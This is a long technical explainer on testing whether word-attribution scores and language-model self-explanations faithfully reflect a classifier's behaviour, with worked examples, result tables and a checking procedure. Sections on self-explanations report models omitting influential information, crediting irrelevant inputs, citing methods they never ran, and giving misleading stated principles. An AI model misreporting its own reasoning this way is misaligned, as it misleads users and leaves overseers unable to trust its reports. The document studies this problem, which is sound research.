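The comprehensiveness of "moving" is below zero because the classifier gives "negative" a higher probability without that word. The sufficiency of "not" and "good" together is also below zero, because keeping only those two words amounts to removing "moving".

The two measures rank the pairs of words differently. "Not good", which most readers would choose as the reason for the negative label, scores better on sufficiency. "Not" and "moving" score better on comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves "good" on its own, which the classifier classifies as very positive. A developer who reports only one of the measures can therefore choose the wrong highlight.

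Comprehensiveness also favours methods that compute their scores by removing words. When the test removes one word, comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score on the probability scale, so no method can beat leave-one-out. LIME and Kernel SHAP also compute their scores from texts with words removed, which partly explains their lead over gradients or attention in deletion tests.

The result depends on how many words count as "top-scored". DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that people marked per text in each dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. In a four-word review, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent all round up to one word, and 50 per cent is two words. If "not" is ranked first and "good" second, the average of the one-word and two-word comprehensiveness scores is 0.464.

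Such a figure means little without a comparison, because some models lose confidence no matter which words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random rankings too. These are their results for film reviews, with a measure of how well each ranking matched the words people marked (higher is better).

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
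| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention came closest to the human marks, but removing its top words had the smallest effect of the three methods. Removing LIME's top words had the largest effect, but its highlights matched the human marks barely better than chance. Someone choosing a method by how sensible its highlights look would have chosen attention.

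The gap was wider on reports of medical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the human marks, compared with 0.014 for random order, yet attention's comprehensiveness of −0.002 was no better than random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was poor (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.43) and deleting words barely affected it. Even LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.006.

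### Texts unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that classifiers learn from complete sentences. Deleting "good" leaves the fragment "Not but moving", and the model's output on it may reflect how the model handles nonsense rather than how it used "good". Such a fragment is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for comparison texts that resemble the training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state that scores can be faithful only if the model has learned to handle the altered inputs that define them.

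The objection applies to the scores as well as to the test. If LIME fits its scores to a model's behavior on fragments and the test also uses fragments, LIME can do well even if the model treats whole reviews differently. Deleting words in random order is a partial control, since it also produces fragments. But deleting "not" can leave a grammatical sentence, while deleting a random noun often doesn't, so the control and the method may damage the text to different degrees.

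A developer can mask words with placeholders instead of deleting them, but a placeholder may be just as unfamiliar to the model. Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence keeps the text natural, but the new word also affects the prediction. Replacing "good" with "awful" therefore measures something different from replacing it with "long".

Another reply is to retrain the model, as in ROAR, a procedure by Hooker and colleagues that DeYoung and colleagues contrast with their own measures. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from the data and trains a new model on what is left. The shortened texts are then typical of the new model's training data, and a large loss of accuracy indicates that the removed features were informative. But the new model can rely on different words from the original. If a developer deletes "Python" from every review, the retrained classifier can learn to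 use "Monty" and lose no accuracy, even though the original relied entirely on "Python". Retraining also takes a lot of computation, as it requires a new model for every fraction of words removed.

Developers who control a model's training can prepare it for missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by masking words in the training texts during fine-tuning, the last stage of training on a particular task. It also tests statistically whether masked texts still resemble what the model has learned from. Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to pretraining. Their language model Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. By their own figures, its average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Training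 with masks addresses the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, and it doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect between "not" and "good".

### An audit with deletion and with placeholders

Delaunay measured how much the choice between deletion and placeholders matters. He tested leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Kernel SHAP on log-odds, and a random ranking on 100 texts with a small language model of 0.8 billion parameters. Some texts were pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The rest were emergency-room notes that a program assembled from templates. Each note contained one or two clinical warning signs and some neutral history, and a third also had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. These are the results for sorting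 the notes into three levels of urgency.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, placeholders | Sufficiency, deletion | Sufficiency, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.385 | 0.059 | 0.119 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 | −0.022 | 0.094 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 | −0.065 | 0.019 |
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 0.446 | 0.400 | −0.053 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.393 | 0.394 |

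Replacing words with placeholders instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness for all four methods and doubled it for the random ranking. The sentence pairs and a yes-or-no version of both tasks showed similar shifts. All four methods scored far above the random ranking with both deletion and placeholders, so their advantage does not depend on one way of removing words. Their order is less certain, because LIME led on comprehensiveness with deletion, Kernel SHAP led with placeholders, and the differences were small both times.

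When Delaunay deleted words, sufficiency was negative for LIME and both versions of Kernel SHAP, meaning that the model was more confident in its label when given only the top-scored words than when given the whole note. He attributes this to the neutral and alarming sentences, which dilute the evidence in the full note, much as "moving" does in the review. This explanation is less certain because every sufficiency figure on the three-level task became positive when he used placeholders instead, although the same kinds of sentences were missing. The model may simply be overconfident when given a bare string of clinical terms.

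Delaunay also ran Kernel SHAP on 24 texts with each of four models. Comprehensiveness was between 0.54 and 0.59 for three models and 0.39 for the fourth. The lower figure could mean that the scores were worse for that model, or that the model depended less on any particular word. Comprehensiveness is therefore better for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

### Tests with a known answer

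A developer can avoid some of these doubts by training the model to use a known shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes such a test for text classifiers. The developer adds a shortcut to the training data, such as a meaningless word that occurs only in texts with one label. After training, the developer confirms that the model has learned the shortcut, for example by adding the word to new texts and checking whether the prediction changes. A faithful method should then rank the added word at or near the top.

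The paper applied this test to the four most popular methods for text classifiers in a range of configurations. Some configurations that earlier studies had dismissed found the shortcuts better than ones those studies had recommended. A good result for "integrated gradients" in general therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation works well. Details such as how the software combines a word's many gradient values into one score can also affect how well it works.

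Delaunay planted the rule in the model's instructions instead of its training data. Under the rule, the model had to label a routine medical note "immediate" if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". He tested single words, alternatives, combinations and decoys, and kept only the cases where the model followed the rule. The four larger models followed 88 to 97 per cent of the rules, but the smallest followed only 34 per cent. For a rule with k active code words, the table gives the share of them that each method ranked among its top k words.

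| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either of two, both present | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of three, all present | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Two required together | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| One code word and a decoy | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Leave-one-out missed many of the redundant code words, because deleting one leaves another to trigger the rule. LIME also missed many, probably because it gives most weight to nearly complete texts, which still contain at least one code word. When there were three alternative code words, LIME did not do much better than the random ranking. Kernel SHAP found every code word. It also gives a lot of weight to very short texts, where a code word often stands alone. There were only 22 to 28 cases per rule, but the results are consistent with the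 formulas.

These tests are easier than explaining an ordinary prediction. Removing a single code word lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, whereas the evidence in a film review is usually weaker and spread over many words. A method that fails to find a planted word is unsuitable for finding shortcuts of that kind, but success with "velvet" doesn't mean that its scores for "superb" are right.

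Even when the scores identify every code word, they don't show how the rule combines them. Shapley values give two code words equal credit whether either is enough or both are required. The highlights look the same, but deleting one word reverses the decision only when both are required. Delaunay distinguished the two rules by scoring pairs of words, where a negative score means that the words are redundant and a positive one that they work together. When either word was enough, the pair scores identified the rule in 82 per cent of cases using probabilities and in all 28 using log-odds. When both were required, they identified it in 100 per cent of cases using probabilities and 92 per cent using log-odds.

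The template program recorded where it had put the warning signs in each synthetic note, and Delaunay counted how many top-ranked words came from them. For the three urgency levels, the share was 55 per cent for leave-one-out, 48 per cent for Kernel SHAP and 33 per cent for a random ranking. Leave-one-out did best here, although it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods on the same task. Delaunay treats the count as a test of plausibility, because the model may not have relied on the warning signs even when its label was right.

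### When methods or models disagree

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do for "good", or because of random sampling. Delaunay compared Kernel SHAP's word rankings from smaller samples with its ranking from 1,024 shortened texts. The top fifth of the words overlapped by 63 per cent with 128 shortened texts and by 84 per cent with 512. The comparison covered only ten texts, but a developer who compares LIME with Kernel SHAP using 128 shortened texts could easily mistake noise for a difference between the methods.

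Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested several methods on internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences from film reviews. They trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from 116 of these features, then scored each feature with each method. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed the features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The correlation between the scores and the size of these shifts was at most 0.28, and no method reliably predicted their direction.

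Part of this mismatch may come from the design, since the scores explained the small network but the shifts occurred in GPT-2 itself. The conclusion about agreement still holds, because methods that miss the same things will agree. In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of sentences by editing them in known places. The scores identified the affected features fairly well when the edit added a sentiment-bearing clause (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all when it deleted the only sentiment word (0.52).

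Two equally accurate models can also have contradictory attributions for the same text, as Madsen and colleagues point out. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In the "Monty Python" case, one training run might put the weight on "Python" and another on "Monty". Any ranking that orders the two words the same way for both models is then wrong about at least one model. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models, which gives the two words about equal credit and leaves them unordered. The average describes what such models tend to rely on, but the classifier that labelled a particular review may have used only one of the words.

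### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with leave-one-out scores and looked for very different weights that would leave a network's output on the same text almost unchanged. They reasoned that if many sets of weights produce the same decision, none of them can be the explanation. Serrano and Smith instead erased heavily weighted words until the prediction changed and counted how many it took.

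Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized Jain and Wallace's test. They trained entire models that imitated the original model's predictions while using different attention weights, and also found that some attention weights carry useful information about a model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that models with the same predictions reach them in similar ways. More experiments of either kind could not resolve that difference.

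DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention weights can mislead because, by the time a network applies attention, the numbers for each token already contain information from the words around it. A large weight on "good" may therefore reflect "not good". In their tests, attention did clearly better than a random ranking on film reviews but hardly better on fact-checking, where its comprehensiveness was 0.037 against 0.034 for the random ranking. Attention is thus a weak guide to what a model relied on, and how weak depends on the task, which is the kind of graded answer that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

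Some researchers turned to models that select a few passages and then predict from those alone. The prediction can't depend on text that the second step never receives, so DeYoung and colleagues regard the selected passages as faithful by construction. On film reviews, such models in their benchmark had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.92, against 0.97 for the model that read everything. The selected passages also don't show why the first step chose them or how the second step used the words in them.

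A developer can also make attributions misleading on purpose, whichever side of the attention dispute one takes.

### What scores cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on using scores to learn how a model behaves near a given input, for instance whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The limit applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline inputs. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

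Suppose the user has to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the scores alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user recognizes it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem is that for every rule the user might follow,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule guarantees better results than guessing.

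When an attribution method satisfies completeness, a feature's score doesn't show whether raising the feature slightly would increase or decrease the model's output. For example, two models could each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. If both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. The first model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising beyond the actual value. The second model's output might climb to 1.2 at a feature value of 0.8 and then fall, passing 1 at the actual value. Raising the feature slightly above 1 would then increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

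The proof requires a model class flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. It also requires that features can vary around their current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. Because the proof concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether the problem also arises in more ordinary conditions. In a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. On eight datasets of tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tables, but no method did on the images.

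The theorem does not directly cover word deletion, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. Word counts, TF-IDF values and the numbers inside a language model come closer to its conditions. Users can still make the same mistake with words. Deleting "good" from "not good but moving" makes the prediction more positive, but a user who sees that the word has a positive Shapley value might conclude that deleting it would make the prediction more negative.

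The scores are reliable for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Someone who wants to know how the classifier's output changes without the word "good" can delete it and run the classifier again.

### Checks for a single classifier

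The easiest check is to run the attribution software on a logistic regression trained on the same texts. The developer can calculate the correct scores for this model and compare them with the software's output, which exposes reversed signs, misaligned colours and similar programming errors. Passing this check shows only that the software works on a simple model.

Repeating the explanation with different random seeds reveals sampling noise but can't detect errors that recur in every run. Leave-one-out, for example, gives identical scores each time it is run on a deterministic classifier, yet it missed many of the redundant code words.

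The deletion test needs more queries. With five cut-offs, comprehensiveness and sufficiency take at most ten queries per text, plus one for the full text, or about 1,100 for 100 texts. Ten random rankings add up to 10,000 more. The test is worth running twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with placeholders. If a method does no better than the random rankings, there is little reason to show its highlights. If it does much better in both versions, its top words influence the output on shortened texts, though the method may still have missed redundant words or misjudged how the model handles a complete text. Small differences between methods are rarely worth acting on. If the difference varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 texts has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the gap in comprehensiveness between LIME and Kernel SHAP in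 the table of urgency levels.

A developer with access to the training data can also plant a word in it and train a copy of the classifier, which tests the explanation method on the right kind of text and model. Planting two interchangeable words as well as a single one makes the test harder and catches the failures that Delaunay found. The test can't show whether the original classifier has shortcuts.

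Direct queries are better than any general test for checking a suspicion about a particular word. If an actor's name is highlighted in red, a developer can take a few hundred reviews that mention the actor, substitute other actors' names and record how the probabilities change. The sentences stay natural, so the objection about fragments largely no longer applies. If the probabilities hardly change, the classifier treats the name much like the substitutes in those reviews. It might still react to any actor's name, which the developer can test by substituting "the lead actor". Direct queries can only test words that someone already suspects, so the highlights are useful for finding candidates.

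## Asking a language model which words mattered

Many developers no longer train their own classifier. They prompt a general language model to classify a review as positive or negative, and the model outputs the label as text. They can then ask the same model to list the words that decided its answer. This list is a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Getting it takes one extra query, whereas leave-one-out deletion takes 67 for a review of 66 words.

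### A list is more generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. It computes the label "negative" from the instructions and the review, and the list of words from those plus the label and the request for a list. A leave-one-out score depends on the classifier's behaviour by definition, because it is the difference between two of the classifier's outputs. The list is not computed from any such comparison. The same weights produce the label and the list, and the network may use some of the same information for both, but the procedure doesn't require it to. A model that has learned from human writing which words make a review negative could produce a sensible list even if it reached the label in some other way.

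In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had ChatGPT score every word of 100 sentences from film reviews on a scale from −1 to 1. In a sentence praising a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", "conflicted" got −0.5 when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label and +0.8 when it gave the label first. The wording of the two prompts also differed, which may account for part of the change. The scores were mostly round numbers such as 0.5. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.7 distinct scores with one prompt and 5.7 with the other, so many words shared a score.

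Asking for word scores can also change the label. ChatGPT classified 92 per cent of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked only for a label and a confidence. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent when the prompt asked for word scores after the label, and to 85 per cent when it asked for them before. In the 88 per cent case, the label came before any scores, so the longer instructions alone must have made the difference. The sample is small, but a developer who adds "and list the important words" to a working prompt may end up explaining a slightly different classifier from the original.

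Asking a model how it arrived at its scores does not help much. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), researchers asked this of three models that had judged whether two database records describe the same thing. None had run a formal attribution algorithm. ChatGPT-5's answers cited formal methods that the researchers could not verify. LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers varied between records in the same dataset, including word similarity, a variant of LIME or SHAP, and a default score of zero for everything.

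### Three forms and how to check them

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes a check for each of three forms of self-explanation, one of which is a word list. Researchers do each check by running the model again.

| Form | Possible output for "not good but moving" | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "not", "good" | A program masks the listed words, and the model classifies the result |
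| Redaction | The review with "not" and "good" masked by the model itself | The model classifies the redacted review |
| Counterfactual | "Very good and moving" | The model classifies the edited review, which should get the opposite label |

The check has to run in a new session. Otherwise, the model might give the desired label because the earlier conversation contains the request for it.

Studies differ in what counts as passing. Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "unknown" and pass a list if the model can no longer classify the review without the listed words. Other researchers allow only "positive" and "negative" and pass a list if the label changes. Suppose a model labels "not good but moving" negative and lists "not" and "good". Masking those words leaves "but moving", which the model might label positive. The list would then pass the second test because the label changed, but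 fail the first because the model could still classify the review from "moving".

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and a task about whether one text implies another. On film reviews, the best form of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama2, the word list for Mistral and the redaction for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama2 model's word lists did well on one question-answering task and on the implication task but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference for that model. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. But they discarded every text the model misclassified, so their results do not cover explanations of wrong predictions, which lay users most need to avoid being misled by.

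A model can pass the check without any insight into itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model will produce consistent answers if it imitates people well enough, both in classifying reviews and in editing them. A list can also pass by being too long, since nobody can classify a review with every word masked, although they did not see this in practice.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar gap between how convincing explanations look and how well they match the model's behaviour in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words the models extracted agreed closely with human judgement but did not reliably give a full account of the decision. Counterfactuals could be highly faithful, but each one needed its own check, which takes one query to see whether the edit changes the label.

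Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with those from leave-one-out and LIME. When ChatGPT gave its label before its word scores, removing the top-scored words lowered its stated confidence by 0.27 for both its own scores and LIME's, and by 0.20 for leave-one-out's. LIME needed far more computation than ChatGPT's self-explanations, averaging 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence. However, the three methods often disagreed about which words mattered, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their tests could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT did not provide probabilities, so they used the confidence figure it wrote in its response, which often stayed the same when a single word was removed.

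### Training a model on computed lists

If a model's lists do not match its behaviour, a developer can train it on lists that do. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama-2. The models classified tweets by sentiment, sentence pairs by whether one sentence implies the other, and news titles by topic.

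For each text, they used leave-one-out with placeholders to find the most influential word. That word became the training answer for the word-list form, and the same text with the word masked became the answer for the redaction form. For the counterfactual form, a Tulu-2 model replaced the word with one that favoured the second most likely label. Each training run used about 50,000 of these examples and 10,000 from Tulu-2's original training, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

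The table gives the share of explanations that changed the larger model's label on new texts, before and after training on the same form and task.

| Form | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (one word) | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

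Seven of the nine results improved, as did eight of nine for the smaller model. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations mostly left the results unchanged or lowered them, so additional training on the task does not explain the gains.

The figures for word lists are low partly because masking one word seldom changes a label. On 1,000 tweets from the training data, masking even the word chosen by leave-one-out changed the larger model's label only 30 per cent of the time. With two labels, no other single word could have done better, because leave-one-out picks the word whose masking lowers the label's probability most. If masking any word takes that probability below one half, masking this one does. A trained model that reaches 0.255 on new tweets has therefore learned most of what it could from leave-one-out. It has presumably also learned the method's weaknesses, such as missing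 redundant words.

Two details weaken these gains. Doi and colleagues reported no significant loss of accuracy, but in their figures the larger model's accuracy on news titles fell from 0.82 to 0.60 after training on word lists for that task. They also excluded explanations that broke the instructions, for instance by editing two words instead of one. Only 1,072 of the larger model's 5,000 counterfactuals for tweets followed the instructions before training, compared with 4,516 afterwards, so the scores of 0.303 before training and 0.595 after it come from different sets of tweets. This problem hardly affects word lists, because more than 4,200 in each set followed the instructions before training.

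The gain from training carried over best for word lists. Although the models had trained on single words, they also produced better lists of any length for tweets, and the larger model's score rose from 0.234 to 0.435. Longer lists pass more easily, but the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length. Training on tweets raised the larger model's score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on news titles. Redactions and counterfactuals did not reliably improve on new tasks.

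Doi and colleagues also report that training a model on one form of explanation improved the others. After training on word lists, the larger model gave better redactions and counterfactuals for tweets. The redaction result is shaky because only 175 of 5,000 met the conditions, down from 1,291 before training. The counterfactual result is based on 1,069 texts, about as many as before. The study did not test whether the improved explanations help people.

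### Stating which information mattered

A word list can fail by leaving out a word that decided the label or by including one that did not matter. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Did the Model Use That?*, though for pieces of supplied information instead of words. They gave models trivia questions along with information such as a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to end with a line stating what the answer depended on.

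To test whether a suggestion had mattered, they asked the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had first given another answer, or if it gave the suggested one in at least three repeats. They left out cases where the model had first given the suggested answer and then gave it in exactly two repeats. An omission is when the final line does not mention an influential suggestion, and a false attribution is when it mentions one that was not influential.

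The table shows some of the results for 1,708 questions.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 32% | 10% |

Nine of the eleven frontier models in the study omitted 69 to 99 per cent of influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, omitted fewer but often credited suggestions that had made no difference.

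The last row shows the effect of CREDIT, the researchers' training method. It replaces only the final line of a model's own responses with one that matches the measured influence, then trains the model on the edited responses. Training a model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning did not work as well. The reasoning then separated influential from other suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.50, but the final line stayed at 0.50, so a lay user who reads only the answer would not have benefited.

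CREDIT also depends on what the training covers. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at reporting its reliance on search results, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised it to 0.84. In 48 of a sample of 50 remaining false attributions, the model credited information that agreed with an answer it would have given anyway. A model listing important words would make the same mistake if it named "superb" in a review so favourable that the label would be positive without it. The removal test is strict here, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect when information reinforces an answer without changing it.

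### The dispute over faithfulness

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations concerns sentences, not word lists. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, each with a yes-or-no question or a similar choice, and collected an answer and an explanation. For each of 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features, five other language models then predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized gain is

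(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, if accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.83, the gain would be 0.08/0.25, or 32 per cent of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer helped almost as much as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from unrelated models. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points across the five model families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though explanations from a model that could not have had such knowledge still produced around nine tenths of the gain.

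Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading: all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although someone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

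In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the label, without access to information about how it reached the label. They also consider deletion tests unsuitable for these models, for three reasons. The same model can give different answers to the same input. Small changes, such as a missing comma, can change a label even if the deleted words did not matter. A model may also ignore the text and answer from its internal knowledge, so it still outputs a sentiment after every word expressing one is deleted.

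Repeating each query addresses the first problem, and masking random words for comparison helps with the second. The third is a reason to run the test. If the label stays the same without the listed words, it did not depend on them alone, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that such a result can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. The listed words may still have mattered, because other words in the review may carry the same information. Either way, a lay user should not treat the list as the full reason for the label.

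The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues compared real cases without deleting anything, so the objections to deletion do not apply to their result. But they measured an average over many explanations, which cannot show whether the particular explanation a user sees is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues want developers to judge explanations by whether they help people act, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They do not claim that explanations carry no information about a model's behaviour.

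Another study of free-text explanations is harder to interpret because its result depends on the scoring method as well as on the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used LIME to score the words of a question twice, once for their effect on a model's answer and once for their effect on its explanation. For two Llama models on four sets of questions, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. Training could raise the agreement, but a gain under one method did not carry over to the other.

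*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the word weights of linear classifiers trained on the same tasks. When the language model's label was wrong, its explanation included more words that counted against the linear classifier's predicted class. But when the linear classifier is right and the language model is wrong, those words favour the language model's label. An explanation written only to justify that label would also include them, so the pattern is not evidence of faithfulness, and Patil does not claim that it is.

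The evidence on word lists comes mainly from older or smaller models: ChatGPT in 2023, Llama2, Falcon, Mistral and Tulu-2. Mayne's and Zhou's tests of frontier models concern sentences and supplied information. Their results may not transfer to highlights, because a sentence can state that "not" reverses "good", which a list of the two words can't express. Word lists have the advantage that a program can mask exactly the words listed.

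### Checking a list before a user sees it

The following procedure combines the checks above. It assumes a review of 66 words and a list of at most five.

1. Get the label from a prompt that asks for nothing else, and run it five times. If the labels differ, treat the case as uncertain and show no list.
2. In the same session as one of those labels, ask for up to five words copied exactly from the review, in a fixed format. Have a program reject any word that does not occur there. If a word such as "not" occurs more than once, ask which occurrence the model means.
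3. Open a new session for each further query. Mask the listed words and run the original label prompt five times, then do the same with the words deleted. Record the probability of the label if the service provides it, since five words in a long review may lower it without changing the label.
4. Choose five random sets of the same number of words and run the review once with each set masked and once with it deleted. The list passes if removing its words affects the label or its probability clearly more than removing the random words does, with both masking and deletion.
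5. If the list passes, show it as words that the model named and that a test supported, not as the model's complete reasoning. If it fails, show scores computed from outside the model, or no highlights.

This takes 26 queries, compared with 67 for leave-one-out, but it can miss an influential word that the list leaves out. Masking each of the other 61 words in turn would find some of these omissions, but it would then take more queries than leave-one-out, and the developer might as well show the computed scores. A sensible compromise is to run the longer check on a few hundred texts with known labels before release and count omissions and idle words separately. The sample should include plenty of texts that the model misclassifies, and their pass rate should be reported separately, because a list that passes mostly on correct predictions offers little protection when the model's label is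 wrong.

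## Showing the scores so that lay readers read them correctly

A display can give readers the wrong idea of even a faithful score. Every way of turning scores into marks on a text leaves something out. The table below shows this for the review "A dull plot, but superb acting", where "dull" scores −1.8, "plot" −0.3, "superb" +2.4 and "acting" +0.2.

### What each display leaves out

| Display | What the reader sees | What the reader can't see |
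|---|---|---|
| Top word only | "Superb" | "Dull" offsets three quarters of it |
| All four words, plain marks, one colour | Four identical marks | "Superb" counts twelve times as much as "acting", and two words count against the label |
| All four words, graded, one colour | "Superb" and "dull" dark, the others pale | "Dull" counts against the label |
| All four words, graded, two colours | "Superb" deep green, "dull" fairly deep red | Which side wins, and how narrowly |
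| The same, with "positive, 65 per cent" | The marks and the result | The constant of +0.1 and any feature that isn't a word |

The number of marked words matters more in longer texts. Suppose a review contains "superb", with a score of 2.4, and six mildly negative words with scores of −0.5 each, and the constant is zero. The total is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the classifier labels the review negative. Marking only the top word highlights "superb", which counts against that label. Marking only the evidence for the predicted class highlights the six weak words and omits the strongest word in the review. One alternative is to mark words in order of absolute score until they cover a fixed share of the sum of absolute scores. Here, covering 80 per cent requires marking "superb" and four of the negative words.

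Graded colours need a scale. If the highest score in each text gets the deepest colour, "acting" turns deep green in a review where it is the only scored word, even though it adds just 0.2 to the log-odds. Using the same scale for all texts avoids this, but one extreme score can then make almost every other word look pale.

Marking phrases instead of words changes what the reader learns about the review "not good but moving". A word display based on Shapley values colours "good" pale green, and a reader may conclude that the classifier missed the negation. A phrase display gives "not good" the two words' combined score of −1.5 and colours it red. This is closer to how people read the review, but it hides that "good" on its own counts towards "positive".

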